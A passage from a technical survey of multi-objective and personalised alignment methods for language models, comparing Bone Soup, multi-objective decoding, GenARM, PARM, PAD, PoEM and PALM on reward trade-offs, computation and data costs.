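Xie and colleagues chose $\gamma$ from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training each version for a fifth of the usual number of steps and keeping the one with the highest hypervolume. They also moved the averaged model slightly further from the reference model, by an amount tuned on validation data.

In the three experimental tasks, T5-large answered questions from supplied passages, and Llama-2-7B acted as a general assistant and summarised Reddit posts. The table gives hypervolumes, where higher is better. The researchers ran multi-objective decoding and Rewards-in-Context only on the assistant and summary tasks.

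| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | Multi-objective decoding | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | **1.24** |
| Assistant: helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | **1.24** |
| Summaries: faithfulness, human preference | 0.61 | 0.62 | **1.23** | 1.12 |
| Questions: factuality, relevance | 0.28 | – | – | **0.35** |
| Questions: completeness, relevance | 0.82 | – | – | **0.86** |
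| Questions: factuality, completeness | 0.17 | – | – | **0.20** |

On summaries, Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume than Bone Soup and a higher average combined reward (2.03 compared with 1.89), but it followed the user's weights less reliably. For every pair of preference settings, Xie and colleagues checked whether each reward rose or fell with its weight. This held for all pairs with Bone Soup and 82% with Rewards-in-Context. Only six of the 11 Rewards-in-Context settings were on the Pareto front.

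On question answering, Bone Soup came close to MORLHF on all three pairs of objectives and had a better front on the two that included completeness. MORLHF's hypervolumes aren't comparable because its fronts had only two or three points. When all three objectives were combined, Bone Soup's front dominated MORLHF's, which dominated Rewarded Soups'.

Two further tests help explain the gains. The first kept Bone Soup's models but used the preference weights directly as coefficients, without inverting the mixing matrix. The result was worse than Rewarded Soups on the factuality-completeness pair and only slightly better on the other two pairs, so the inversion matters. The second used eight different mixing matrices, most of them less symmetrical, and all eight had better hypervolumes than Rewarded Soups. The exact proportions therefore seem to matter less than whether the rewards are mixed at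 all.

Part of Bone Soup's gain has little to do with averaging. A single reward model can give misleading signals, and training on several made reinforcement learning more stable. When T5-large trained on factuality alone, it moved away from the reference model so quickly that training stopped early. Training on mixed rewards produced higher factuality, even though factuality had less weight. This explains why Bone Soup also did better at the extremes, where the two-parameter example predicts a loss. A developer might get some of the same benefit by training the single-objective models more carefully.

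*Merge and Guide* (2025), which uses Bone Soup as the first stage of a larger method, reports a similar lead in another comparison, with a hypervolume of 2.563 versus 2.048 for Rewarded Soups. Xie and colleagues used reward models and GPT-4 as judges, with no human evaluators, and tested at most three objectives.

### An independent test

Lee and colleagues ran each of the same methods five times when they tested their own method. They set $\gamma$ to 0.7 and left out the final step away from the reference model, because the released code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. They also measured how often the two reward models in each pair agreed on which of two responses was better. Unrelated rewards would agree 50% of the time, and lower agreement means more conflict.

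| Objectives | Agreement | Rewarded Soups | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | 8.79 | 6.60 | **9.48** |
| Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | 5.54 | 4.55 | **6.98** |
| Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | 0.92 | 1.32 | **1.47** |

Bone Soup had a higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all three pairs, and its worst-served user got a higher combined reward. It also beat Rewards-in-Context on summaries, reversing the original result.

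Its lead over Rewarded Soups was smallest (8%) where the rewards conflicted most and largest (59%) where they conflicted least. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because hypervolume depends on the scale of the rewards and the chosen reference point, but they don't support the idea that stronger conflict alone makes plain averaging worse. This fits the two-parameter example, in which the loss depends on unequal curvature.

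The same researchers found that Bone Soup's front collapsed on the assistant task at some values of $\gamma$, especially 0.6, the value that Xie and colleagues had selected for question answering. The original paper describes the method as robust to the choice of $\gamma$.

The size of the coefficients may be the reason. At $\gamma = 0.6$, a user who cares about only one of two objectives gets coefficients of 3 and −2. When Shi and colleagues tried these on ordinary single-objective models, the combined model just repeated one word. Bone Soup can use them because its models are much more alike, so the same coefficients move the parameters a shorter distance. But these coefficients also magnify any random differences between the two training runs, five times as much as Rewarded Soups does for the same user. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the coefficients are 1.33 and −0.33, and the differences grow by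 a factor of only 1.7.

### Different coefficients for different layers

Bone Soup still applies the same coefficients to every parameter. In the two-parameter example, averaging the original single-objective models with coefficients of 0.5 for $x$ and 0.8 for $y$ would produce the best possible model. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to train small components called gates, which set separate coefficients for each layer and adjust them to the context. This makes the combined model more flexible than a fixed average, but the coefficients can no longer be calculated simply from the user's preference weights, and parameters within the same layer may still need different coefficients.

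## Combining models while they write: multi-objective decoding

Multi-objective decoding combines the next-token probabilities of the single-objective models without changing their parameters. Shi and colleagues, who also proved that parameter averaging can miss the best trade-off, derived the method from the closed-form optimum. In theory, the right combination of probabilities is exactly the policy that MORLHF is meant to produce. However, that result applies to whole responses, while a language model writes one token at a time.

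### Multiplying the policies

Suppose each single-objective model has reached the closed-form optimum for its own reward, $\pi_i = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r_i/\beta)/Z_i$. Raising each policy to the power of its preference weight and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} Z_i(x)^{-w_i}\right] \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

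The preference weights sum to one, so the reference model appears once. The term in square brackets depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when the products are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves the reference model multiplied by the exponential of the combined reward divided by $\beta$, which is the optimum for that user.

The table applies the rule to the pharmacist's three responses. Their scores for completeness and brevity were (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (4, 4) for C. The table assumes a uniform reference model, $\beta = 1$ and equal preference weights.

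| Response | Completeness model | Brevity model | Plain average | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.75% | 0.005% | 49.9% | 42.2% |
| B | 0.005% | 99.75% | 49.9% | 42.2% |
| C | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | **15.5%** |

The product gives C the same 15.5% as training directly on the combined reward. A plain average of the probabilities gives it only 0.25%, because averaging is equivalent to picking one of the two models at random. Multiplying favours responses to which neither model gives a very low probability. The completeness model gives A a high probability but the brevity model gives it almost none, so in the product A is less than three times as likely as C.

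The calculation works only because the KL penalty stops each model from putting all its probability on its highest-reward response. The small probabilities left on other responses reflect how good those responses are. Shi and colleagues give an example without a penalty, in which each of two models always gives its own highest-reward response. Both models give zero probability to two further responses, one a good compromise and the other a poor one, so no method that uses only the two models can tell which is which. The researchers prove that the same problem affects every penalty that allows probabilities to fall to zero in this way. For penalties that prevent it, they derive other rules, such as a weighted harmonic mean.

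The rule also assumes that all the models were trained with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. If one of them was trained with half the $\beta$ of the others, its objective counts for twice as much as the user asked. The scale of each reward matters just as it does in MORLHF, since both methods have the same optimal policy.

### One token at a time

Nobody can calculate the product for every possible response, so the decoder applies the same rule to each token:

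$$\pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the decoder adds the models' log-probabilities, each multiplied by the user's weight for that model.

Applying the rule token by token can give different results from applying it to whole responses. Suppose the completeness and brevity models each give 50% to two possible openings. After the first opening, both models give the same probabilities to every ending. After the second, the completeness model gives 99% to a long ending and 1% to a short one, and the brevity model does the reverse. With equal weights, the whole-response rule chooses the first opening 83% of the time, because every answer with the second opening is very unlikely under one of the models. The token-by-token rule chooses each opening half the time,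 because it rescales the probabilities at every token and so discards the information that the models' probabilities will differ after the second opening.

Shi and colleagues instead look for a single response, the one that is most probable under the reference model among those whose combined reward reaches some threshold. They prove that the response with the highest product solves this problem for a suitable threshold, and they search for it greedily by taking the best token at each step. Greedy search can miss the best response, which they list as a limitation. In the pharmacist example, even a decoder that found the most probable response would never return the balanced answer, C, because A and B are each more probable.

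The models must share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, because the decoder multiplies their probabilities for the same token. They don't need the same architecture, size or starting parameters, all of which matter for parameter averaging. If they started from different reference models, the product is still optimal, but relative to a blend of those reference models.

The decoder also accepts weights below zero or above one. A negative weight reverses an objective, so a model trained to be harmless can help produce harmful text.

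### Results on summaries, assistants and safety

Shi and colleagues first trained versions of Llama-2-7B with PPO and scored their outputs with reward models. On Reddit summaries, where the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness, multi-objective decoding generally had a better Pareto front than both Rewarded Soups and MORLHF. MORLHF's lower front suggests that its training, which lasted only 100 batches, stopped short of the optimum. The decoder may also have moved further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues could not measure this because greedy decoding doesn't define a distribution to compare with the reference model's, so they offered sample responses as evidence instead.

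For a general assistant, multi-objective decoding produced a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups on every pair of objectives drawn from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MORLHF still did better than decoding on harmlessness and humour. The researchers also combined all three objectives, and the table shows the combined reward at some of the weights they tried.

| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Multi-objective decoding | Parameter averaging |
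|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | **1.28** | 1.18 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | **0.65** | 0.51 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | **0.44** | 0.39 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | **0.37** |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | **0.70** |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | **1.27** |

The paper's headline 12.8% improvement in overall reward comes from the row with equal weights. The difference is 0.05 points, and the percentage has little meaning because rewards have no natural zero. If every reward were one point higher, the same difference would be a 3.6% improvement. At these weights, decoding scored higher than averaging on harmlessness and humour but much lower on helpfulness (0.15 compared with 0.49). Averaging scored higher overall at the three settings shown, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

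For the safety experiments, the researchers trained Alpaca-7B with DPO on separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Combining models during decoding generally beat averaging their parameters, but MODPO, which required extra training runs, did slightly better than both.

The size of decoding's advantage over averaging varies across later comparisons. In the Bone Soup experiments, the two methods had almost equal hypervolumes. In a test on safety data in *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), decoding scored 89.96 and Rewarded Soups scored 69.79.

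### Combining three Tulu models

Another experiment combined three existing models, which parameter averaging can't do because the models differ in size. CodeTulu-2-7B specialises in programming. Tulu-2-HH-13B learned from preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Tulu-2-Ultra-13B from general ratings of quality. Shi and colleagues tested the combinations on reasoning, mathematics and programming, and measured how much of the output was toxic. The weights in the table follow the order in which the models appear.

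| Model or weights | Reasoning | Mathematics | Programming | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTulu-2-7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Tulu-2-HH-13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | **0** |
| Tulu-2-Ultra-13B | 49.4 | **49.5** | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | **55.7** | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | **45.1** | 0.58 |

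All three combinations reasoned better than any single model. With a weight of 0.75 on the programming model, CodeTulu, the combination also beat that model at programming. The paper reports gains of 7.9 to 33.3% on the three ability tests for this setting, but these are measured only against CodeTulu. Tulu-2-Ultra was still better than the combination at mathematics.

With equal weights, the combination performed worse at programming than any of the three models alone, so a combination's performance does not always fall between those of its components. This combination also fits the theory less closely than the earlier ones, because the programming model learned by imitation. The method applies to that model only if we assume that its training maximised some unstated reward.

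### When the component models are imperfect

Real single-objective models never quite reach their optimum. Shi and colleagues limit how much this can matter:

$$V^* - V \;\le\; 2\,e^{C} L$$

The left-hand side is the combined policy's average KL divergence from the true optimum. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the penalised reward that the user loses. $L$ is the largest error in any trained model's log-probability for any response. $C$ bounds how far the trained models, and the ideal models they approximate, lie from the reference model.

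The factor $e^C$ can be large. In the pharmacist's example, $C$ is at least 4.24, so the limit is at least about $138L$. But ordinary preference weights don't need this factor. A weighted average of log-probabilities that are each wrong by at most $L$ is also wrong by at most $L$, and rescaling adds at most $L$ more, so the divergence can't exceed $2L$.

Even this tighter bound is of little practical use, because $L$ refers to whole responses. An error of 0.01 in the log-probability of each token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound also covers only errors in the component models, not the loss from choosing one token at a time.

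In a more informative experiment on HelpSteer, the researchers trained three versions of Mistral-7B, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They deliberately stopped training early, then combined the models with equal weights during decoding. With the usual KL penalty, the combination's average score over five qualities was 59.5, compared with 57.8 for parameter averaging and 59.0 for the best single model. With two less common penalties, the combination still beat parameter averaging but scored slightly below the best single model.

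### Rewards for single tokens

Multi-objective decoding still requires a fine-tuned policy for each objective. Reward-guided decoding starts from the same closed-form optimum, but keeps one language model frozen and uses a reward to adjust its next-token probabilities.

An ordinary reward model scores complete responses, but the decoder has to choose each token before the response is complete. One early method, ARGS, applies the reward model to the unfinished text. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes the resulting token scores as noisy. Another method, Transfer-Q, generates a continuation for each candidate token and scores that, which is slow.

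Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, solve the problem by giving the reward model the form of a language model. The reward for a response is a sum with one term per token:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the total higher for the response that labellers preferred. This form excludes nothing important, because any reward can be turned into the logarithm of a probability distribution by subtracting a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels as it does in DPO.

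With several objectives, the developer trains one such reward model for each and combines them with the frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{r_i}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i/\beta}$$

This is another product of next-token probabilities, so it differs from the whole-response optimum in the same way as multi-objective decoding.

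Xu and colleagues first tested a single objective, general human preference, on 300 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. GenARM was about level with a model trained by DPO, winning 51.4% of comparisons with ties counted as half. ARGS scored 26.9% and Transfer-Q scored 33.7% against the same DPO model. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q took 130.5 seconds.

A small reward model can also guide a much larger language model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, GenARM closed more than 70% of the performance gap between the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 before and after DPO training. This helps developers who can run a large model but can't afford to fine-tune it.

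GenARM's front for helpfulness and harmlessness was better than that of Rewarded Soups and comparable to MORLHF's. However, as its coefficient on helpfulness rose from 0 to 1, its coefficient on harmlessness fell from 5 to 0, so a user's stated preference weights would need converting before the decoder could use them.

### One reward model for every set of weights

Lin and colleagues argue that GenARM's reward models can conflict because they are trained separately. Their method, PARM, instead trains one reward model that takes the user's preference weights as input. An ordinary low-rank adapter is the product of two thin matrices. PARM inserts a small square matrix between them. Part of this matrix is the same for all users, and the rest is calculated from the user's preference weights. Training draws preference weights at random and minimises the sum of the objectives' losses, weighted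 by them.

The table shows results for Alpaca-7B on safety data at 11 sets of weights. The last column is the average combined reward, which the paper calls the mean inner product of weights and rewards.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | **113.38** | **2.59** |

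GenARM had the second-best hypervolume but gave users the lowest combined reward. Its set of models included good trade-offs, but users often didn't get the one that suited their weights. Combined reward is therefore the more relevant measure for personalisation.

PARM also outperformed GenARM and a version of multi-objective decoding when a 7-billion-parameter model guided one with 65 billion. That version multiplies the large model's probabilities by the factors by which fine-tuning changed the small models' probabilities. With three objectives and a 1.1-billion-parameter guide, PARM's hypervolume was 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM and 42.9 for multi-objective decoding.

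PARM adds up the objectives' losses, so, like DPO loss weighting, it doesn't aim at MORLHF's optimum. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss based on pairs labelled by their combined score, which brings the target closer to the user's actual preference. It also replaces PARM's separate parameters for each objective with one set of features extracted from the text, which it scales and shifts according to the user's weights. On safety data, these changes raised the hypervolume by 18.5% and the average combined reward by 30.2%.

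In PAD, Chen and colleagues let users describe their preferences in words. Their reward model converts the description into a list of numbers $\mathbf{w}_p$ that says how much each feature of the text matters. The frozen model proposes its ten most probable next tokens, and the decoder picks the one with the highest score:

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \beta\, \mathbf{w}_p^{\top} \log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

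The fraction compares the reward model's features after training with those before training. Unlike in the earlier formulas, a larger $\beta$ here gives the reward more weight.

The paper's main result is a win rate of 84% against the starting model, but this version of PAD targeted one objective at a time, while most of the methods it was compared with balanced three. The next table shows results when all the methods balanced helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on the Personalized Soups prompts.

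| Method | Average reward-model score | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | **0.85** | 78% |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.74 | 74% |
| MORLHF | 0.68 | 33% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.63 | 59% |
| MODPO | 0.25 | 68% |
| Preference prompting | 0.18 | 76% |
| Personalized Soups | −0.09 | **81%** |

The two kinds of judge rate MORLHF and Personalized Soups differently, but both rate PAD and multi-objective decoding fairly high. In GPT-4's ratings, preference prompting came within two points of PAD. PAD took two to three times as long as ordinary generation and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory. Amulet and MATO avoid training a reward model by using prompts to guide the token probabilities.

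### PoEM: finding the weights from scored examples

All these methods need to be told what the user wants, as weights or in words. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, work out the weights from examples. Their aim is to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, using only models already trained on other rewards. They extend the multiplication rule to coefficients $\alpha_k$ that need not sum to one:

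$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-\sum_k \alpha_k}\, \prod_{k} \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\alpha_k}$$

If the coefficients do sum to one, the reference model drops out and the formula is multi-objective decoding.

To find the coefficients, the developer scores a small set of responses with the new reward. Each existing model assigns every response an implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio between the model's probability for that response and the reference model's. The developer subtracts each prompt's average from both the new scores and the implicit rewards, then uses linear regression to find the mixture of implicit rewards that best matches the new scores. The decoder then applies the formula token by token, which Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge only approximates the whole-response rule.

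The researchers checked the predictions by running the reinforcement learning. The first targets were weighted sums of the original rewards. For 32 combinations of simple text measures such as formality and readability, PoEM's median error was between 0.19 and 0.28 of the reward gained by training, depending on how they set the coefficients. A second training run with a different random seed had an error of 0.12. On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length.

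Two models can get similar rewards but behave differently. When the component models were trained with GRPO, PoEM's token probabilities were closer than the reference model's to those of the trained model in all 32 cases. When they were trained with DPO on fixed responses, this was true in only 13 of 32 cases, although the errors in reward were about as small as with GRPO.

Combining many models also weakened the effect, because changes in different directions partly cancelled out and left the mixture too close to the reference model. For the models trained on text measures, the researchers had to scale the combined change up to the typical size of the individual changes.

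More surprisingly, combining existing models may also work for rewards that are not weighted sums of the original ones. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 models on different rewards and found that their parameters had changed in almost unrelated directions. Yet the changes in the models' output probabilities varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards, so a new reward may push the model in a direction that existing models already cover. In one test, a prediction from five models trained on smaller reward models was closer to a model trained on a larger one than a second training run was.

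This doesn't work for every reward, but the regression helps predict when it will fail. The researchers measure how much of the new reward's variation the existing models explain on responses left out of the regression. They count a prediction as failed if it recovered less than half the reward gain and was no closer to the trained model than the reference model was. Three of the 23 predictions rated as well covered failed, compared with 15 of the 27 rated as poorly covered. Making the combined change stronger did not fix the failed predictions.

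This approach is appealing for personalisation because a user could score some responses instead of choosing weights. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test this with people, who would give fewer and less consistent scores than a program. Most of their language models had only 0.6 billion parameters. A rare fault could also go unnoticed if it never appears in the scored examples.

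## What the methods cost in computation, memory and labelled data

Most of the cost of personalisation depends on the number of objectives, $n$, and the number of different sets of preference weights a service offers, $m$. The table shows what each method needs. A forward pass is one run of a network to predict the next token.

| Method | Training runs | Reward models | Models to store | Forward passes per token | Labels needed |
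|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | $m$, with reinforcement learning | $n$ | $m$ | 1 | Comparisons or scores for each objective |
| MODPO | $m$, without reinforcement learning | $n-1$ | $m$ | 1 | Comparisons for one objective, comparisons or scores for the others |
| Parameter averaging | $n$ | $n$, or none with DPO | $n$, plus an average for each set of weights in use | 1 | One dataset per objective |
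| Multi-objective decoding | $n$ | $n$, or none with DPO | $n$, all in memory at once | $n$ | One dataset per objective |
| Preference-conditioned model | 1, but longer | Usually $n$ | 1 | 1 | One dataset per objective, though some versions need every response labelled on every objective |

The single run in the last row can take as much training time as separate runs. Gupta and colleagues compared their preference-conditioned model with parameter averaging of two single-objective models. They trained the preference-conditioned model for two passes through the data and each single-objective model for one, so the total training time was the same.

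### The price of a grid of weights

If preference weights go up in steps of $1/k$, the number of possible sets is

$$m = \binom{k+n-1}{n-1}$$

With steps of a tenth, this gives 11 sets for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

Zhou and colleagues measured the computation needed to train one model in GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Training took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF in their safety experiment, and 9.4 and 34.0 in question answering. MODPO needs less computation because it doesn't generate new responses during training, so a developer can score the fixed dataset once and reuse the scores for every set of weights.

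The next table shows the safety figures multiplied by the size of the grid. The last column applies if a developer trains one model per objective at the MORLHF rate and then averages or combines the models.

| Objectives | Sets of weights | MORLHF | MODPO | One model per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 152 hours | 44 hours | 28 hours |
| 3 | 66 | 911 hours | 264 hours | 41 hours |
| 5 | 1,001 | 13,814 hours | 4,004 hours | 69 hours |

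The table is only an illustration, based on measurements from a 7-billion-parameter model with low-rank adapters, trained for two objectives on a 10,000-item dataset. It treats a run as taking the same amount of computation with five objectives as with two, although MORLHF with five objectives has to run three more reward models on every response. It leaves out reward model training, labels, failed runs, the search for good settings and testing of the finished models. It also doesn't measure quality, and an averaged model may be worse than one trained for the user's own weights.

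Even so, the totals are not enormous for a model of this size. On the eight GPUs that Zhou and colleagues used, 264 GPU hours take 33 hours and 911 take just under five days. The computation becomes a serious obstacle when the model is larger, when there are more objectives, or when the developer has to repeat the whole process for each new version of the underlying model.

A service that offers only a few presets may not save any computation by averaging. With two objectives, training the two single-objective models takes 28 hours, enough to train six MODPO models. But if the developer trains the single-objective models with DPO, which takes about as long per model as MODPO, they take only 8 hours, and averaging uses less computation for any service with more than two presets.

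### Serving many users at once

A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 66 complete models would need 924 gigabytes. In a typical model of this size, with 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, a rank-16 adapter on the four attention matrices of every layer has about 16.8 million parameters and takes up 34 megabytes, so all 66 adapters would need only 2.2 gigabytes.

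Speed is harder to preserve when each user has a separately averaged model. To generate a token, the processor has to read all the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic when serving a single user. Services therefore batch requests so that one read serves many users. An Nvidia A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so it reads a 14-gigabyte model in 7 milliseconds. In little more than that time, it can generate one token for each of 32 users who share the model. If each user has a separate model, the 32 copies need six processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and generating the same 32 tokens requires reading 32 times as many parameters.

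Gupta and colleagues consider this a reason why parameter averaging may be difficult to use in production. A service has to compute a new average whenever a query comes with different weights, which they expect to be expensive even with adapters. Some of the cost is avoidable, however. If $M_0$ is a matrix in the shared model, $\Delta_i$ is the change made by adapter $i$, and $h$ is the layer's input, then

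$$\Big(M_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big)h = M_0 h + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta_i h$$

The service can calculate $M_0 h$ for a whole batch and then add each user's mixture of adapter outputs, without building the averaged models. It still has to run all $n$ adapters in every layer, but these are small.

Models trained with MORLHF or MODPO run at normal speed, but a service with 66 of them divides its requests among them, so each batch is smaller. Multi-objective decoding avoids this because every user needs the same $n$ models and only the final combination differs. But every model has to process every token, so three objectives take about three times the computation. The models also take up more memory, which Shi and colleagues reduce with a set of low-rank adapters or by spreading the models across several machines.

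A preference-conditioned model takes the fewest resources to serve, because all users share the same parameters and each user's preference weights add only a few tokens to the prompt.

### A few models instead of a grid

A policy trained for one set of weights often does nearly as well at similar weights, so a service may need far fewer than 66 models. Kim and colleagues developed an algorithm, PALM, that looks for a small *portfolio* of policies with a good option for every user. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be a policy's average combined reward at weights $w$, minus the KL penalty. A portfolio meets the standard if, for every possible $w$, it contains a policy $\pi$ with

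$$J_w(\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\max_{\pi'} J_w(\pi') - \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the losses the developer is willing to accept, one proportional and one fixed.

PALM starts with a grid of candidate weights and trains a policy for one of them. It then checks which other candidates the existing policies already serve well enough, and trains another policy only if some candidate remains. PALM can check a candidate without training a policy for it because the combined reward of any fixed policy changes linearly with the weights. The best possible reward at a point between two others therefore can't exceed the corresponding weighted average of the best rewards at those two points. Suppose the best combined rewards are 6.0 at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and 6.2 at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At equal weights, no policy can then score more than 6.1. If an existing policy scores 6.0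 there, a new one could add at most 0.1, and the developer can skip the run. At the end, PALM removes any policies that the others make redundant.

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio meets the standard with $\varepsilon \le 2\mu$, and that its size is at most

$$n\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{n-1}$$

where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set how fine the grid is, and $\delta$ also shrinks as they do. This limit on size is too loose to be useful in practice. With $\mu = 0.05$, which allows a proportional loss of 10%, and $\alpha = 0.01$, it permits 1,109 policies for two objectives and about 923,000 for three.

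The experiments needed portfolios of three to six policies. The table shows the largest portfolio reported for each task. The last three columns compare PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. They give the worst shortfall at any of the test weights, relative to a policy made for those weights.

| Task | Objectives | Policies tried | Policies kept | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
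|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 6–13 | 3 | **2.3%** | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 2 | 8 | 4 | **0.04%** | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| General assistant | 3 | 14 | 6 | **0.00%** | 1.0% | 26.3% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 11–12 | 5 | **6.8%** | 14.6% | 41.3% |

On HelpSteer, PALM tried at most 12 of the 14,911 candidates in its grid. For three objectives, trying 14 sets of weights instead of 66 would reduce the GPU hours in the earlier illustration from 264 to 56 with MODPO, and from 911 to 193 with MORLHF.

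The comparison favours PALM in one respect, because PALM trained 11 or 12 policies on HelpSteer and kept the most useful five, while the other portfolios contain every policy trained for them. The comparison is fair for a developer who mainly wants to limit the number of models to store and test, but not for one who wants to limit training. In a further test with similar numbers of runs, replacing PALM's grid with an evenly spaced one generally made the results worse, though by a smaller margin. The safety and assistant tasks used multi-objective decoding, so their policies were decoder settings that required no training. All the scores came from reward functions or reward models, not from users.

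Evenly spaced weights can waste a model. In one example, the safety system was asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, and it gave almost the same answer with equal weights as with all the weight on the second objective. With the weights PALM selected, 0.70 and 0.30, it gave the opposite answer. The example also suggests that portfolios could help users choose a model, as well as save money. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. Such a user could compare a few finished models instead.

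HelpSteer's responses have scores on 19 objectives, and the researchers chose four that overlapped little. When they tested the same portfolios on all 19, the shortfalls grew only moderately, because many of the scores rise and fall together. But most of the new test weights spread a user's concern over many objectives, so the result is little evidence of how well the portfolios serve someone who cares mainly about one of the 15 left out.

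### Labels for every objective

Besides computation, the methods need judgements of responses on every objective. Gupta and colleagues note that the comparisons for different objectives usually come from separate datasets, with different prompts and responses. Most of the methods can work with separate datasets, because a single-objective model needs only the dataset for its own objective, and a reward model trained on one dataset can score the responses in another. But controllable preference optimization, a preference-conditioned version of DPO, needs each response to be labelled for all the objectives. Gupta and colleagues describe collecting such labels as laborious and probably expensive, even with an AI labeller.

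The dataset also limits which objectives a service can offer. The labellers of BeaverTails judged helpfulness and harmlessness, not humour, so a developer who wants to add humour needs new labels and, for most methods, a new reward model. Going from two objectives to three expands a MORLHF or MODPO grid from 11 sets of weights to 66. The 11 old models still suit users who don't care about humour, so the developer has to train 55 more. Parameter averaging and multi-objective decoding need only one new model.

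An AI labeller can cheaply judge old responses on a new objective such as humour, but the labels will contain little information about it if none of the responses is funny.

Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, because an earlier model wrote the responses being compared. Zhou and colleagues had an unusually good match, because they started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, the model that wrote the BeaverTails responses. A developer who applies the same data to a newer model starts with a worse match. Even the online method of Gupta and colleagues avoids only part of the problem, because its reward models still learned from a fixed set of judgements.

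### Which users the data must include

A developer can avoid labelling objectives separately by learning them from many people's overall choices. The usual assumption is that user $i$'s reward has the form

$$R_i(x,y) = \lambda_i^\top \phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features that all users share and $\lambda_i$ says how much user $i$ values each one. The features play the part of objectives and $\lambda_i$ that of preference weights, but training has to discover both.

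This works only if the users differ enough. Suppose every labeller has the nurse's weights of 0.2 for completeness and 0.8 for brevity. An answer that scores 9 for completeness and 2 for brevity is worth 3.4 to all of them, and so is any other answer with the same weighted sum. However many comparisons they make, the two scores can't be worked out separately from their choices, so the resulting model can't serve the student. Labellers with the student's weights would value the first answer at 7.6, and only scores of 9 and 2 give both totals.

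*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalises this requirement as the condition that the users' $\lambda_i$ span every direction of the features that could change which response is best. It is enough for the average of $\lambda_i \lambda_i^\top$ over users to have full rank, meaning that every combination of features matters to at least one user. If the condition holds, a simple learner that repeatedly fits the data and acts on its best estimate loses a bounded total amount of reward, however long it runs. The paper also states that without this diversity, the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

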